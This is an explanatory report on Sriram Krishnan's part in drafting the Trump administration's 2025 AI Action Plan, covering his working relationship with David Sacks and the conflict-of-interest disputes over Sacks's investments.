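# Sriram Krishnan's role in shaping the Trump administration's AI Action Plan

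## Krishnan, his White House post and the AI Action Plan

Sriram Krishnan, an American technology executive and investor, was senior White House policy adviser on artificial intelligence (AI) from January 2025 to 30 June 2026. While he held the post, the Trump administration produced its main statement of AI policy, "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan", and began to carry it out. The plan, released on 23 July 2025, recommends steps for federal agencies, from faster permits for data centres to tests of AI models for national security risks.

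It is hard to tell how much of this was Krishnan's doing. Axios, in *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), called him and David Sacks, Trump's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, "key architects" of the administration's AI agenda. The Milken Institute, in *Sriram Krishnan*, a speaker biography, calls him "a key architect" of the plan itself. Three officials signed the plan, and Krishnan is not among them. Advisers of his rank rarely sign anything, so evidence of his influence comes largely from colleagues, reporters and Krishnan himself. These accounts are not equally reliable, and a conference biography deserves rather little trust because it normally comes from the speaker's own side.

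### From Microsoft to the White House

Krishnan was born in Chennai, India, in 1984. He moved to the United States in 2007 to work for Microsoft and became a citizen in 2016. He spent just over six years in Seattle, mostly on Microsoft's cloud computing service, Azure, according to Axios' *What to know about Sriram Krishnan, whose AI appointment sparked MAGA outrage* (2024). He then held senior product jobs at Snap, Facebook, Yahoo and Twitter. His work included Facebook's Audience Network, an advertising business, and Twitter's home timeline. In 2021 he became a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a large Silicon Valley venture capital firm, and none of these jobs was in policy.

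Krishnan's tie to Sacks goes back at least to Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter, which Andreessen Horowitz helped finance in 2022. Axios reported that Krishnan became the firm's emissary there and spent time in the "war room" with Musk's friends, including Sacks. Brady (2026), in *Senior AI Advisor to Leave Trump Administration*, adds that Krishnan advised Musk on revamping the company. In 2023 Krishnan moved to London to open Andreessen Horowitz's first office abroad and invest in young cryptocurrency companies. In November 2024, before Trump had offered him or Sacks a job, he announced that he would leave the firm at the end of the year.

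Trump announced Krishnan's appointment to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) on 22 December 2024, along with several other science and technology posts. In the announcement, which TechTarget quoted, Trump said Krishnan would work closely with Sacks and "help shape and coordinate AI policy across government".

The public response was mostly about immigration. Krishnan had written on X, "Anything to remove country caps for green cards", a post quoted in Mukherji's *Indian-Americans slam 'racist' comments by Trump supporters over visa scheme*. Green cards grant foreigners permanent residence, and the caps limit how many people from any one country can receive them each year. As a result, applicants from India face an 11-year wait, according to the South Asian Herald. Laura Loomer, a far-right activist and Trump ally, found the post and called the appointment "deeply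 disturbing", New Lines Magazine reported. She also called Krishnan's position "not America First policy" and accused the technology executives around Trump of trying to enrich themselves, according to Fortune (2024).

Musk and the entrepreneur Vivek Ramaswamy argued the other side, and the dispute widened to skilled immigration in general. Axios reported that the attacks on Krishnan quickly turned openly racist, and that some critics wrongly claimed he had taken a position on H-1B visas, the temporary permits many foreign engineers work on. Sacks defended Krishnan, writing that he wanted to change the country caps and had not asked to end all limits, and that he would have "no influence over U.S. immigration policy".

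The plan released seven months later is consistent with that assurance. Many of the people and companies that sent the White House comments beforehand, including Google, had stressed immigration as a source of AI talent, but the plan makes no recommendation on it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called this the plan's most notable omission, but an unsurprising one given how contentious immigration was among Trump's backers. No published account establishes whether the row over Krishnan contributed to the omission.

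### What an adviser can do

A White House policy adviser cannot hand out funding or issue rules, powers that Congress gives to departments and agencies. An executive order quoted in USAFacts' *White House staff definition* gives the president's assistants "no authority over anyone in any department or agency" and lets them direct only their own staff. The president can hire such advisers without Senate approval, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Advising the President* (2018), and can dismiss them just as easily.

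White House advisers can still matter a great deal. Brookings (2008), in a book about the White House staff, described them as having "zero legal authority in their own right" while all of the president's authority passes through their hands. An adviser who writes the first draft of an order decides what everyone else will argue about, and any of that wording left when the president signs becomes an instruction to the whole executive branch. Advisers who call meetings also decide which agencies and companies get a hearing, and those who can reach the president, or someone the president listens to, can get stalled disputes settled.

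Before the White House releases a document, its drafters send it to the agencies for comment and approval, and officials there push back. This is known as the interagency process. Dean Ball, who worked on the Action Plan at OSTP, wrote in *America's AI Action Plan*, a post in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, that without the agencies' comments the document "would be far weaker". His account suggests that no one person should get credit for the text.

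Michael Kratsios directs OSTP and is also Trump's science adviser. Only the OSTP post requires Senate approval, according to Physics World's *Trump nominates AI experts for key science positions*. Before joining the first Trump White House, Kratsios was chief of staff to the investor Peter Thiel (Axios, 2024). In December 2024, Trump created a post for Sacks, a venture capitalist and former PayPal executive, announcing that he would "guide policy for the Administration" on AI and cryptocurrency (Fortune, 2024).

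Sacks's informal title was "AI and crypto czar". *The Debate Over Selected Presidential Assistants and Advisors* (Schwemle, Tatelman and colleagues, 2009) explains that some people use "czar" as shorthand for a long job title, while others use it to suggest that the White House is gathering power. The word confers no legal power. Sacks was a special government employee, a temporary official who may serve at most 130 working days in a year. Krishnan had no such limit, and in 2026 he took a position at the National Economic Council, the White House office that coordinates economic policy.

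### The order of January 2025

On 20 January 2025, the day he took office, Trump revoked President Joe Biden's main AI order, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. Biden's order had set safety, security and civil rights requirements for AI systems, according to AI Law Wiki's *Executive Order 14179*. AI Law Wiki attributes the repeal to Executive Order 14179, which Trump signed three days later, but the US Code note reproduced by Counsel Stack attributes it to Executive Order 14148, which he signed on his first day.

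The repeal left in place what agencies had done under Biden's order over almost fifteen months. Trump addressed that work on 23 January with Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The order made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Trump told three officials to review everything agencies had done under the old order, and told agency heads to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. He gave the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which supervises agencies' spending and administration, 60 days to rewrite two Biden-era memoranda on the government's use and purchase of AI.

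Trump gave the same three officials 180 days to write and submit a plan for achieving the new policy. They were the assistant to the president for science and technology (Kratsios), the special adviser for AI and crypto (Sacks) and the national security adviser (by July, Secretary of State Marco Rubio). They were to coordinate with the president's economic and domestic policy advisers, the director of OMB and the heads of relevant agencies. The order let the science adviser and the national security adviser, but not Sacks, decide which agencies were relevant. It does not mention Krishnan's post. Any work he did on the plan was as a member of staff to the officials responsible for it.

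The 180 days ran out on 22 July 2025, and the White House published the plan a day later.

### What the plan contains

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens with a two-page introduction that ends with the names of Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio. Its three pillars cover innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security, and contain thirty objectives in all. Each objective has a heading, a paragraph or two of reasons, and a bulleted list headed "Recommended Policy Actions".

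Sources give different lengths for the plan. CSET describes 23 pages, while the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, describes "a 28-page blueprint" in *The AI Action Plan* (2025). East Carolina University's library catalogues the White House's *America's AI action plan* (2025) at "ii, 24 pages". The numbered text ends on page 23, and the cover, two front pages and two back pages bring the file to 28. The number of actions is usually given as "more than 90", as in Global Government Forum's *US federal government launches action plan to 'win AI race'* (2025). The document has 103 bullets, and one of them, on national security tests, appears twice in identical words.

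The innovation pillar is by far the largest, with 15 objectives and 58 of the 103 actions. It begins with deregulation. OMB would work with agencies to find and repeal rules that hold back AI, and agencies awarding AI funding would consider how heavily a state regulates the technology. Another objective, on political bias, would have the government buy large language models, the systems behind chatbots, only from developers who ensure that their products are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, would also remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guide to managing AI risks. CSET points out that the guide does not specifically mention misinformation.

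Much of the rest of this pillar is less partisan. The AI Action Plan proposes a research hub in the Labor Department to study AI's effect on jobs. It also calls for DARPA, the Defense Department's advanced research agency, to start a programme on interpretability, the effort to work out why a model produces the output it does. The plan acknowledges that the inner workings of the most advanced systems are "poorly understood" and treats this as an obstacle to using them where lives are at stake.

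The infrastructure pillar has eight objectives and 29 actions. Its premise is that American permitting rules and a stagnant power supply will hold AI back unless the government speeds up construction. Agencies would create new exemptions from full environmental review for data centres and offer federal land for them. Grid operators would keep existing power plants running for longer and connect new sources sooner. The sources listed are advanced geothermal, nuclear fission and nuclear fusion, and CSET noted the absence of solar and wind. The pillar also covers training electricians and other tradespeople, and defending power, water and similar systems against attacks that use AI.

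The international pillar, with seven objectives and 16 actions, aims both to expand AI exports and to tighten export controls. These aims are in tension because the more chips American firms ship abroad, the more there are to track. The plan calls for American companies to sell allies the whole American AI stack, meaning the chips, cloud services, models and applications together. The Commerce Department would collect proposals from groups of companies, and federal lenders and diplomats would help close the deals. The plan also calls for tighter export controls, the rules under which the Commerce Department can forbid or license the sale of a technology abroad. Commerce would develop new controls on components of chip-making machines, and officials would explore features that reveal which country an advanced chip is in.

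This pillar also contains the plan's main provision on dangerous capabilities. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models, would work "in partnership with" developers to evaluate the most advanced models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Their cooperation is voluntary, as the plan recommends no law to compel it.

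### One objective from start to finish

The AI Action Plan sets a goal and then assigns a related task to a particular office in the third objective of its innovation pillar, "Encourage Open-Source and Open-Weight AI". Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and run the model. The objective's opening paragraph gives the reasons for wanting such models. Start-ups can build on them without depending on a single supplier. Businesses and governments can run them on sensitive data without sending it to an outside company. Academics need access to a model's parameters for rigorous experiments.

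The AI Action Plan also gives a strategic reason for supporting open models. They could become world standards in some fields, so the United States should have leading ones "founded on American values". Under the plan, whether to release a model openly is "fundamentally up to the developer", and the government should only provide a supportive environment.

Five actions follow, the first of which concerns the price of computing power. A company that wants a lot of it must often sign a long contract with one of the giant cloud providers, which most academics and many start-ups cannot afford. The AI Action Plan suggests that NIST, OSTP and the National Science Foundation help industry develop a market like those for commodities, which buyers can get immediately or at an agreed price for later delivery. The second and third actions would expand the National AI Research Resource, a pilot programme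 that gives researchers access to computing, data and models, and establish it for the long term. The fourth would have OSTP publish a new strategy for federal AI research. The fifth would have the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, another Commerce Department agency, bring interested parties together to promote open models among small and medium-sized businesses.

None of the five actions sets a deadline or a budget, and none pays anyone to build an open model. The stated goal is American leadership in open models, but the actions mostly make computing cheaper for people who might build or study such models and encourage small firms to use them. The actions are narrower than the goal because the plan was written to stay within what agencies can already do. Ball described it as a catalogue of steps that the government can take "with existing funding and statutory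 authorities" over one to three years.

### Recommendations, not commands

The plan has no legal force of its own, so it places no legal duties on agencies or companies. Its purpose, according to the introduction, is "to articulate policy recommendations that this Administration can deliver". The law firm McDermott Will & Schulte described these to clients as "nonbinding policy goals" in *White House releases 'America's AI Action Plan'* (2025). AGORA, a database of AI policies, lists the plan as "enacted" in its entry *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). Readers could mistake that for the status of a statute, though the entry adds that the plan applies mainly to the government and not to the private sector.

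Agencies are to "consider" or "explore" some actions and to "mandate" or "require" others. One of the firmest proposals, on biosecurity, would require every institution with federal research money to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen both orders and customers. But nobody has a new obligation until an agency with power over the grants writes that condition into them.

The AI Action Plan relies mainly on existing powers, so most of the work did not have to wait for Congress and could produce quick results. This also makes the results limited and easy to reverse. OMB can press agencies to consider a state's AI laws before they send it money, but it cannot cancel those laws. A later president could drop the whole programme, much as Trump dropped Biden's.

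The AI Action Plan's recommendations bind no one until an official with the relevant power acts on them. Trump acted on some the day the plan was published, when he signed three executive orders on data centre permits, AI exports and political bias in models. The rest depended on dozens of offices carrying them out and on someone in the White House following up with those offices. In January 2026, Kratsios told a House subcommittee that he and his team were coordinating that work across the government (Kratsios, 2026).

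## Who wrote the Action Plan

Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio signed the AI Action Plan, and Ball's newsletter post on launch day named them as its authors. Within weeks Ball had left the government and was telling interviewers that he had done most of the writing. "For the vast majority of that process, I personally held the pen," he told Statecraft, a newsletter about how government works, in *How to Write the AI Action Plan*. Both accounts can be true, because White House staff routinely write documents for their superiors to sign.

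Other accounts give Krishnan a central role. In *Silicon Valley's elite descend on D.C. to celebrate Trump's AI Action Plan*, Goldman (2025) reported for Fortune that Sacks and Krishnan had "produced the report over the past six months". Krishnan's farewell post of June 2026 lists "architecting and publishing" the plan among his achievements. In *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down*, Constantin (2026) described him as the adviser who had shaped the plan.

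金融界's *特朗普前AI顾问斯里拉姆・克里希南拟募集5亿美元AI风投基金* (2026), a Chinese financial news story about the venture fund Krishnan is raising, makes the strongest claim about his role. It credits him with leading the drafting, under Sacks. Its details about the fund match those in The Information's *Ex-Trump AI Adviser Sriram Krishnan Targets Raising a $500 Million Venture Fund*, which describes Krishnan more loosely as "a key AI adviser". The drafting claim deserves little weight because it is background in a business story, and 金融界 cites no source for it, though it cites three unnamed people for the news about the fund.

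Goldman gives no source for her sentence either, and she does not mention Ball. "Produced" could mean anything from writing the text to supervising the people who did. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group that tracks officials' ties to industry, says only that Krishnan helped draft the plan and several other AI policies, even though a group that objects to industry influence has good reason to make a former venture capitalist's role sound large. One online claim, that Krishnan is among the plan's credited authors, is wrong.

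Krishnan's term "architecting" matches the label "key architect" that the Milken Institute and Axios have given him. If he meant that he decided what the plan would be like and left the writing to others, his claim does not conflict with Ball's.

The House Science, Space, and Technology Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a briefing paper for the hearing at which Kratsios testified, credits OSTP with leading the plan's development. The paper cites OSTP's own website for this, so the committee was probably repeating the office's account of its role. Even if OSTP did lead the work, that would not rule out a role for Krishnan, whom Trump had appointed to the office.

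### Before Ball arrived

The idea of an action plan predates the administration. Kratsios described the plan's origins a week after its launch, when he spoke at a Washington think tank in CSIS's *Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios* (2025). While preparing the January order, members of Trump's transition team argued about whether another national AI strategy was the right way to replace Biden's policy. They decided they wanted actions, and quickly, which led to the plan's name and six-month deadline. Kratsios did not say who took which side.

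Ball told Statecraft that OSTP got the lead role on "day two or three" of the administration. He was not there at the time, so he must have heard this from colleagues. OSTP then issued a request for information, a formal call for public comment. Kratsios recalled wondering whether anyone would notice a request from such an obscure office. OSTP received a little over 10,000 responses, according to the total the White House announced in April.

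Krishnan had been in his post since January. The Senate confirmed Kratsios as OSTP director on 25 March. MeriTalk's *Dean Ball Departs OSTP Returns to FAI* reports that Ball arrived in mid-April, so he was at OSTP for roughly the last 14 of the plan's 26 weeks.

Ball came from the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, where he had been a fellow for a year. He explained how he got the job in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean W. Ball on America's AI Action Plan*, a podcast interview from August 2025. A week or two after the 2024 election, he published an article on what the next administration should do about AI. People about to join the administration read it and contacted him, and he ended up talking to Kratsios, who offered him a position before the inauguration. The paperwork then took months. Congress sets OSTP's small budget, so many of its staff formally belong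 to other agencies, universities or non-profits.

On his last day at the White House, Ball said on the AI law podcast *Scaling Laws* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Ball, 2025) that when he was asked to come in, he learned that the job would "heavily involve leading the drafting". MeriTalk's *OSTP Taps Dean Ball as Senior AI Emerging Tech Advisor* lists Krishnan as a member of the team that Ball was joining. OSTP therefore already had a senior adviser on AI when it brought in Ball to lead the drafting, which suggests that Krishnan's superiors did not expect him to write the text.

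Ball told Statecraft that by late April the draft was about 75% similar to the version the White House published. He gave Frazier and colleagues a slightly later date, saying a complete first draft was ready by the end of April or early May. On either account, he had between two and three weeks to cover subjects ranging from power grids to biosecurity.

Ball could work at that speed partly because he had done most of the research before he joined. He advised anyone taking a White House policy job to arrive with their ideas worked out, because they would have no time to do so there. His new colleagues may also have had an outline, notes or some text waiting for him. He said the process started from "a blank sheet of paper", which counts against an existing draft, but the phrase is a common figure of speech. In the same interview he said he was not the plan's only author. He also told Frazier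 and colleagues that the early draft lived on "a very small number of people's computers", but did not say whose.

If Krishnan wrote a substantial part of the plan, he most likely did so between January and mid-April. Published accounts cover those months in the least detail, and Ball cannot describe them firsthand because he was still at Mercatus.

### Thirty reviews at once

From late April until July, Ball took the draft through the agencies, which he found much harder than writing it. Some officials told him that an action was technically the wrong way to reach its goal. Others questioned whether the government should take an action at all, or pointed out that they lacked the staff or money. Every agency also wanted to be mentioned, ideally in every bullet.

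The three executive orders that Trump signed with the plan went through the usual interagency process, in which every agency with a stake comments on shared drafts. Because the plan was not binding, Ball could design a looser process for it.

He split the document by objective and sent each objective's opening paragraph and bullets to the agencies named there, plus any others he thought had a stake. An agency named in only one of five bullets received all five, so that it could see what else the White House had in mind for the same goal. Under this rule, the National Science Foundation would have seen the whole objective on open-weight models, including the actions assigned to other offices. The Commerce Department, which is named throughout the plan, saw nearly everything. Ball estimated that there were 20, or maybe 40, parallel reviews. Agencies got the complete text only at the last minute,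 and even then he asked them to approve only their own parts.

Ball gave two reasons for working this way. The first was the quality of comments. He did not want every official in the government weighing in on every subject, and he thought some of the plan's more interesting ideas would not have survived that. The second was to limit leaks. An official who dislikes a proposal can kill it by giving it to a newspaper, where senior people will read about it and get angry, but an official who has seen only two pages has less to leak.

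The method had a drawback that Ball did not discuss at length. Agencies that saw only fragments could not easily point out conflicts between parts of the plan, such as those over chip exports. That job fell to the few people with the full text. Offices inside the White House had it for about the last month, and even fewer people had it before then.

It also made the person with the master copy unusually important. Suppose two departments each want the plan to give them the lead on the same task. Neither can edit the document, so the person with the master copy has to type in one version, the other, or a compromise, and that becomes the text of the plan. Ball called this "a mechanical reality". It gave influence to an office that, he said, has no formal power and controls no relevant budget.

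White House staff cannot use Google Docs, which Ball understood to be because of the law on preserving presidential records. Comments therefore came back in separate Word files, and he merged them by hand. He joked to Frazier and colleagues, "I was the Google Doc." To prepare for arguments with the agencies, he had AI models play their part and raise likely objections.

Ball's role also grew when Rubio reorganised the National Security Council in late May. The council dominates technology policy in most administrations, but work it had shared with OSTP now moved to OSTP by default, and Ball said that anything vaguely related to AI came to him. So Rubio's name is on the plan because of his office, but his staff gave up part of its role in AI policy halfway through the drafting.

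Ball had limited control over the draft. He needed each agency's consent to the passages about it. He also checked his process with his superiors, and someone determined enough could have appealed to them. Still, he told Frazier and colleagues that everything he cared about deeply and pushed for got in. He had wanted a section on agriculture but left it out because he had too few ideas he was sure of.

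At least one part of the plan fits views that Ball held before he took the job. Nihill noted in *OSTP taps policy scholar Dean Ball as AI, emerging tech advisor* that Ball had defended the AI Safety Institute on his blog when mass dismissals of federal staff threatened it. Some people in Washington wanted to abolish the institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI in June 2025, and the plan gave it a leading role in testing advanced models. Lutnick plainly had more power than Ball over the institute's survival, but the case shows how closely the text can match a drafter's opinions.

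### How much came from industry

Readers could reasonably ask whether the technology industry wrote the plan. Krishnan and Sacks both came from venture capital, and much of the plan, including quicker permits and voluntary safety testing, suits technology companies. Lisa Su, chief executive of the chipmaker AMD, called it "an excellent blueprint" at the launch.

The companies had access. Ball said that every company sent comments, and that he met hundreds of people from outside government, possibly more than a thousand. But many others commented too. Kratsios mentioned Hollywood stars, banks and civil society groups. Ball read many heartfelt letters from individuals, and learned that dairy farmers' groups had views on AI.

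Ball described the usefulness of the ten thousand comments as "heavy-tailed", meaning that a small number helped him enormously and most did not. His example was the electricity supply for data centres, a subject on which he needed to catch up and on which some submissions made detailed, usable proposals. Outside interests probably had the most effect this way, because a drafter with a few weeks and a gap in his knowledge will rely on whoever sends a clear answer, and companies that build data centres can afford to write one. Ball did not say who had sent the submissions he liked.

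A better test is whether companies got what they asked for. They did not on immigration, which Google and many others had raised. The plan also calls for new export controls on components for chip-making machines, and Kratsios pointed out at CSIS that many of these components are American. Such controls reduce American suppliers' sales. Ball said that he and his colleagues turned down many good ideas from the public comments to keep the document short and focused.

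Ball did not always side with technology companies on state regulation either. The companies would benefit if Congress overrode state AI laws, and Ball favoured a national framework. But he told Frazier and colleagues that it was "complete insanity" for a company to expect both such a framework and protection from lawsuits in return for publishing some documents about its models.

In June 2026 Ball announced that he was joining OpenAI to lead a new team on the company's policy and internal governance, as Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) reported. He had left the White House ten months earlier, so the move is poor evidence about what he was doing in April 2025. But it does make it harder to clearly separate the people who wrote the plan from the companies it affects.

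Companies supplied arguments and some of the detail for the plan, and they liked most of the result. But a think-tank scholar with firm opinions chose among their proposals, working for officials who already wanted less regulation. On this evidence, the claim that industry wrote the plan is too strong.

### Krishnan's share

Ball's account gives Krishnan a smaller role than some of the press coverage does, but almost everything known about the drafting comes from Ball, who had a reputation to build when he gave his interviews. The National Cryptologic Foundation's *Dean Woodley Ball* calls him the plan's "primary staff drafter", and the Foundation for American Innovation's *Dean Ball to join FAI as Senior Fellow* (2025) says he "played a key role in drafting" it. The first is a biography and the second is an announcement by his new employer, so both probably rely on what he told the two organizations.

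Even so, he is a fairly good witness. His story is detailed and stayed much the same across three interviews soon after he left, when Kratsios, Sacks and Krishnan were all still in office and could have contradicted him. He claimed less in The Ringer's *American Democracy as We Know It Might Not Survive This Technology* (2026), where he said only that his main work had been "to play a role in the drafting".

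Ball does not mention Krishnan anywhere in the Statecraft interview, but the omission is weak evidence about Krishnan's role. Ball told Frazier and colleagues that he was free to repeat what he had said in internal discussions but not what others had said. Any account he gives under that rule will make him seem to have worked more alone than he did. When he left in August, he publicly thanked Kratsios, Sacks and Krishnan by name, and then "all my other colleagues", according to MeriTalk. Krishnan evidently mattered to Ball's work, but it is unclear from the thanks how.

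Neither Michael Kratsios nor David Sacks, the two men above Krishnan, has clarified his role in the plan. At CSIS, Kratsios named the three officials Trump had made responsible for it. Sacks recruited Krishnan to the administration and said in 2026 that he would remain an outside adviser, according to the Revolving Door Project. That shows confidence in Krishnan but does not connect him to any part of the plan.

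Trump set the plan's overall direction, since the January order made American dominance in AI the goal. Several people can claim credit for the more specific choices. Kratsios traced the export programme to his own travels in Trump's first term, when he struggled to talk foreign ministers out of buying equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. Ball said he had "a lot of creative direction" over the document. Krishnan was the senior adviser on AI and worked closely with Sacks, so he very probably helped to choose priorities, which is the most natural meaning of "architecting". But in describing his role, neither Krishnan nor anyone else has identified a priority that is in the plan because of him.

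The case for Krishnan as the writer is much weaker. From mid-April onward, the evidence points to Ball, and an unsourced sentence in a story about a venture fund is not enough to show that Krishnan led the drafting. Krishnan may well have written passages or suggested changes that Ball typed in, and the Revolving Door Project's more modest wording would cover either.

Even less evidence connects Krishnan with winning the agencies' agreement. Ball described visiting agencies in person to negotiate individual bullet points, and he presented this as his own job. Krishnan had other work that spring. The Milken Institute notes that he joined American delegations on AI to Paris and the Middle East. The Middle East trip was in May, when Ball and the agencies were passing the draft back and forth. Krishnan could still have helped inside the White House, where offices had the whole text for a month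 and Sacks's support mattered a good deal.

Krishnan's claim to "publishing" the plan is easier to accept, because he spent much of the following autumn explaining and defending it in public. By then Ball, who had written most of it, had returned to a think tank.

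## How Krishnan and David Sacks divided the work

Sacks and Krishnan worked together on AI policy in the government for fourteen months. Krishnan later revealed that Sacks had recruited him, according to the Revolving Door Project's profile of him in *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026). Krishnan formally reported to Kratsios but worked closely with Sacks, who had more power but less time than he did.

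### A part-time czar

Sacks's 130-day limit as a special government employee averaged two and a half days a week. The Office of Government Ethics, which oversees conflict-of-interest rules in the executive branch, counts any day on which such an employee receives government pay or does more than trivial work. In return for the limit, special government employees get looser rules, and a private firm may keep paying them for time spent on government business, which regular federal employees cannot accept. Sacks therefore remained a general partner at Craft Ventures, the investment firm he co-founded in 2017.

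Craft Ventures said Sacks split his weeks between Washington and Silicon Valley to stay under his 130-day limit. The White House said it counted only the days he worked as czar. Neither published a total. On 17 September 2025, eight members of Congress, all critics of the administration, asked Sacks for the total in a letter released by Senator Warren's office (2025). They calculated that someone who had worked every business day since the inauguration would have reached the limit on 25 July, two days after the White House published the AI Action Plan. By the date of the letter, 167 business days had passed. The letter cited a report that a White House colleague had said Sacks had "no intention of leaving".

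He stayed for another six months. That could be lawful if he worked no more than about half of all weekdays, but outsiders could not check without a list of the dates he worked.

The limit on Sacks's days probably shaped Krishnan's job too. Sacks was supposed to do almost no White House work on his days off. Krishnan, who had no such limit, was the obvious person to ask when a department wanted an answer on one of those days. This is an inference from the rules, since none of these accounts describes the pair's weekly routine. However, in June 2026 Axios described Sacks as "stepping back from day-to-day involvement", which implies that he had been involved day to day before then.

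### Who dealt with whom

Sacks had the stronger connection to Trump. Fortune reported when Trump appointed him that he had raised money for the 2024 campaign from technology donors, including at an event at his San Francisco home, and was close to Vice President JD Vance. He also convened the forum where Trump unveiled the plan, according to The New York Times' *Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself and His Friends* (2025).

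Sacks's access did not guarantee results. Michigan Public (2025) reported that he argued several times for an executive order against state AI laws and that the White House shelved the idea the first few times. Trump signed one in December 2025. Krishnan attended the Oval Office signing, but that is much weaker evidence of influence than Sacks's repeated arguments for the order. None of these accounts describes Krishnan taking a dispute directly to Trump.

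Sacks seems to have made deals with foreign governments, while Krishnan more often promoted American technology to them. In its profile of Sacks, the Revolving Door Project says he negotiated the May 2025 agreement that let the United Arab Emirates buy American AI chips. In its profile of Krishnan, it says he regularly joined White House delegations and advocated for the American AI stack on those trips. The difference may be smaller than this suggests, since Krishnan was also on the Middle East trip that May and the Project does not say what he did in any negotiations there.

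Axios reported that Krishnan and Sacks had worked with Ryan Baasch, an official at the National Economic Council, to influence AI policy on Capitol Hill and to push for a federal law that would override state AI laws. Sacks spoke publicly for that effort. "We've gotten a very good reception from Capitol Hill," he said in March 2026, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Trump Tech Adviser Sees Path to AI Bill That Even Democrats Like* (2026). He thought a bipartisan law could pass within months.

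Ball and Kratsios both described dealing with federal agencies as their own work. Krishnan or Sacks may have settled a dispute between departments by phone, but nobody has described such a call.

Credit for documents is harder to divide. The Times credited Sacks with drafting part of the plan. The Revolving Door Project attributes the December 2025 order on state laws to Sacks in one profile, and in the other lists it among the policies Krishnan was involved in drafting. Both could be right if Krishnan worked on the text of an order that Sacks was promoting, which would be normal for a policy adviser and a senior official. Neither profile identifies who wrote which passages.

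### What they agreed on

At a Politico conference in September 2025, Krishnan quoted Sacks's view that the government should "let them cook", meaning it should leave American technology companies alone to build. Both men favoured selling American chips widely abroad and wanted to stop states from writing their own rules for AI.

None of these accounts records a policy disagreement between Krishnan and Sacks, and Sacks took Krishnan's side in the row over green cards. But they could have differed over priorities or tactics without any reporter hearing about it. They depended on each other, and Krishnan owed his job to Sacks, so both had good reasons to keep their arguments private.

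Krishnan's influence is harder to measure because he and Sacks wanted much the same things. A policy that Krishnan favoured might have turned out the same without him.

### The dispute over Sacks's investments

Critics objected that both men had come from venture capital and were making policy for an industry they had invested in. Most of the criticism was about Sacks, who had never left his firm.

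Fortune (2025) reported that by March 2025 Sacks and Craft Ventures had sold more than $200 million in cryptocurrency and related holdings, at least $85 million of which was his own. Before he took the job, they had owned Bitcoin, Ethereum and Solana. Sacks had also held shares in the crypto exchange Coinbase and the online broker Robinhood.

Sacks did not have to sell all his investments, because the White House gave him an ethics waiver in a memorandum of 5 March 2025. Federal law normally bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances. A waiver lets them do so, usually because their employer judges the interest too small to sway them, as the White House did with Sacks.

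Senator Elizabeth Warren questioned the waiver in a letter to OGE that May, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025). She pointed out that Sacks's financial disclosure form was not public, so outsiders could not verify the facts the waiver relied on. She also asked whether the White House had consulted OGE before issuing it. Congress was then writing cryptocurrency legislation that could sharply change the value of such assets.

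The most detailed investigation appeared in The New York Times on 30 November 2025. Five reporters examined hundreds of Sacks's investments and counted interests in 708 technology ventures, including 449 in AI and 20 in cryptocurrency, according to BitDegree's *David Sacks Battles New York Times*. BitDegree is a cryptocurrency site and not an especially strong source, but it was relaying figures from a published article. The reporters also noted that Sacks had promised to sell some assets but had not said when he sold them.

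They concluded that Sacks "has positioned himself to personally benefit" from his government role, as quoted by Fortune (2025) that December. Some retellings went further, such as KQED's *How Trump's AI Czar Is Benefiting From Policies He Sets*, which said Sacks had influenced policy "to benefit himself". That is a claim about his motive, which is much harder to support than the quoted conclusion about his position.

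Sacks denied the allegations. He wrote on X that the newspaper had assigned five reporters to find a conflict of interest and had presented him with accusations "which we debunked in detail", according to The Block's *White House AI and crypto czar David Sacks rejects fresh conflict*. He also said he had sold positions worth hundreds of millions of dollars and that serving had "actually cost me a lot of money", Michigan Public reported. He added that OGE had approved his waivers and found no conflicts among his firm's investments.

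His reply answers part of the criticism. The crypto sales were large, and if OGE approved the waivers, that is a good defence against a charge of breaking the rules. But an official needs a waiver only if he has a financial interest in what he is working on, so a waiver does not show that he had none. Sacks could have lost money by selling some assets while his policies raised the value of others. The count of 708 holdings is also inconclusive, because it does not show how much each was worth or how much any policy changed its value.

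### Krishnan's own finances

Critics said less about Krishnan's money. The Revolving Door Project focused on his former firm, Andreessen Horowitz, whose founders were major backers of Trump's 2024 campaign. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave $2.5 million to a pro-Trump political action committee and $12.5 million to one that promotes cryptocurrency. In April, Fortune (2025) named two of the firm's alumni in the administration, Krishnan and Scott Kupor, whom Trump had chosen to run the federal government's personnel office.

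Those connections are part of Krishnan's background and don't show what he owned while in office. An anonymous online dossier, *Sriram Krishnan*, reports finding no public disclosure form, ethics waiver or divestment announcement for him. This is weak evidence that none exists, because the compiler is unknown and because many federal officials file financial reports that the public can get only on request, so a report could exist without appearing online.

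Krishnan had left Andreessen Horowitz at the end of 2024, whereas Sacks worked for an investment firm and the White House at the same time. Former partners at venture firms often keep a share of the profits from funds raised during their time there, but it is unclear whether Krishnan did.

### The changes of March 2026

The partnership changed within a week. On 25 March, the White House named the members of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), with Sacks and Kratsios as co-chairs. The next day, Sacks told Bloomberg Television that his time as a special government employee had ended, Bose reported for Reuters.

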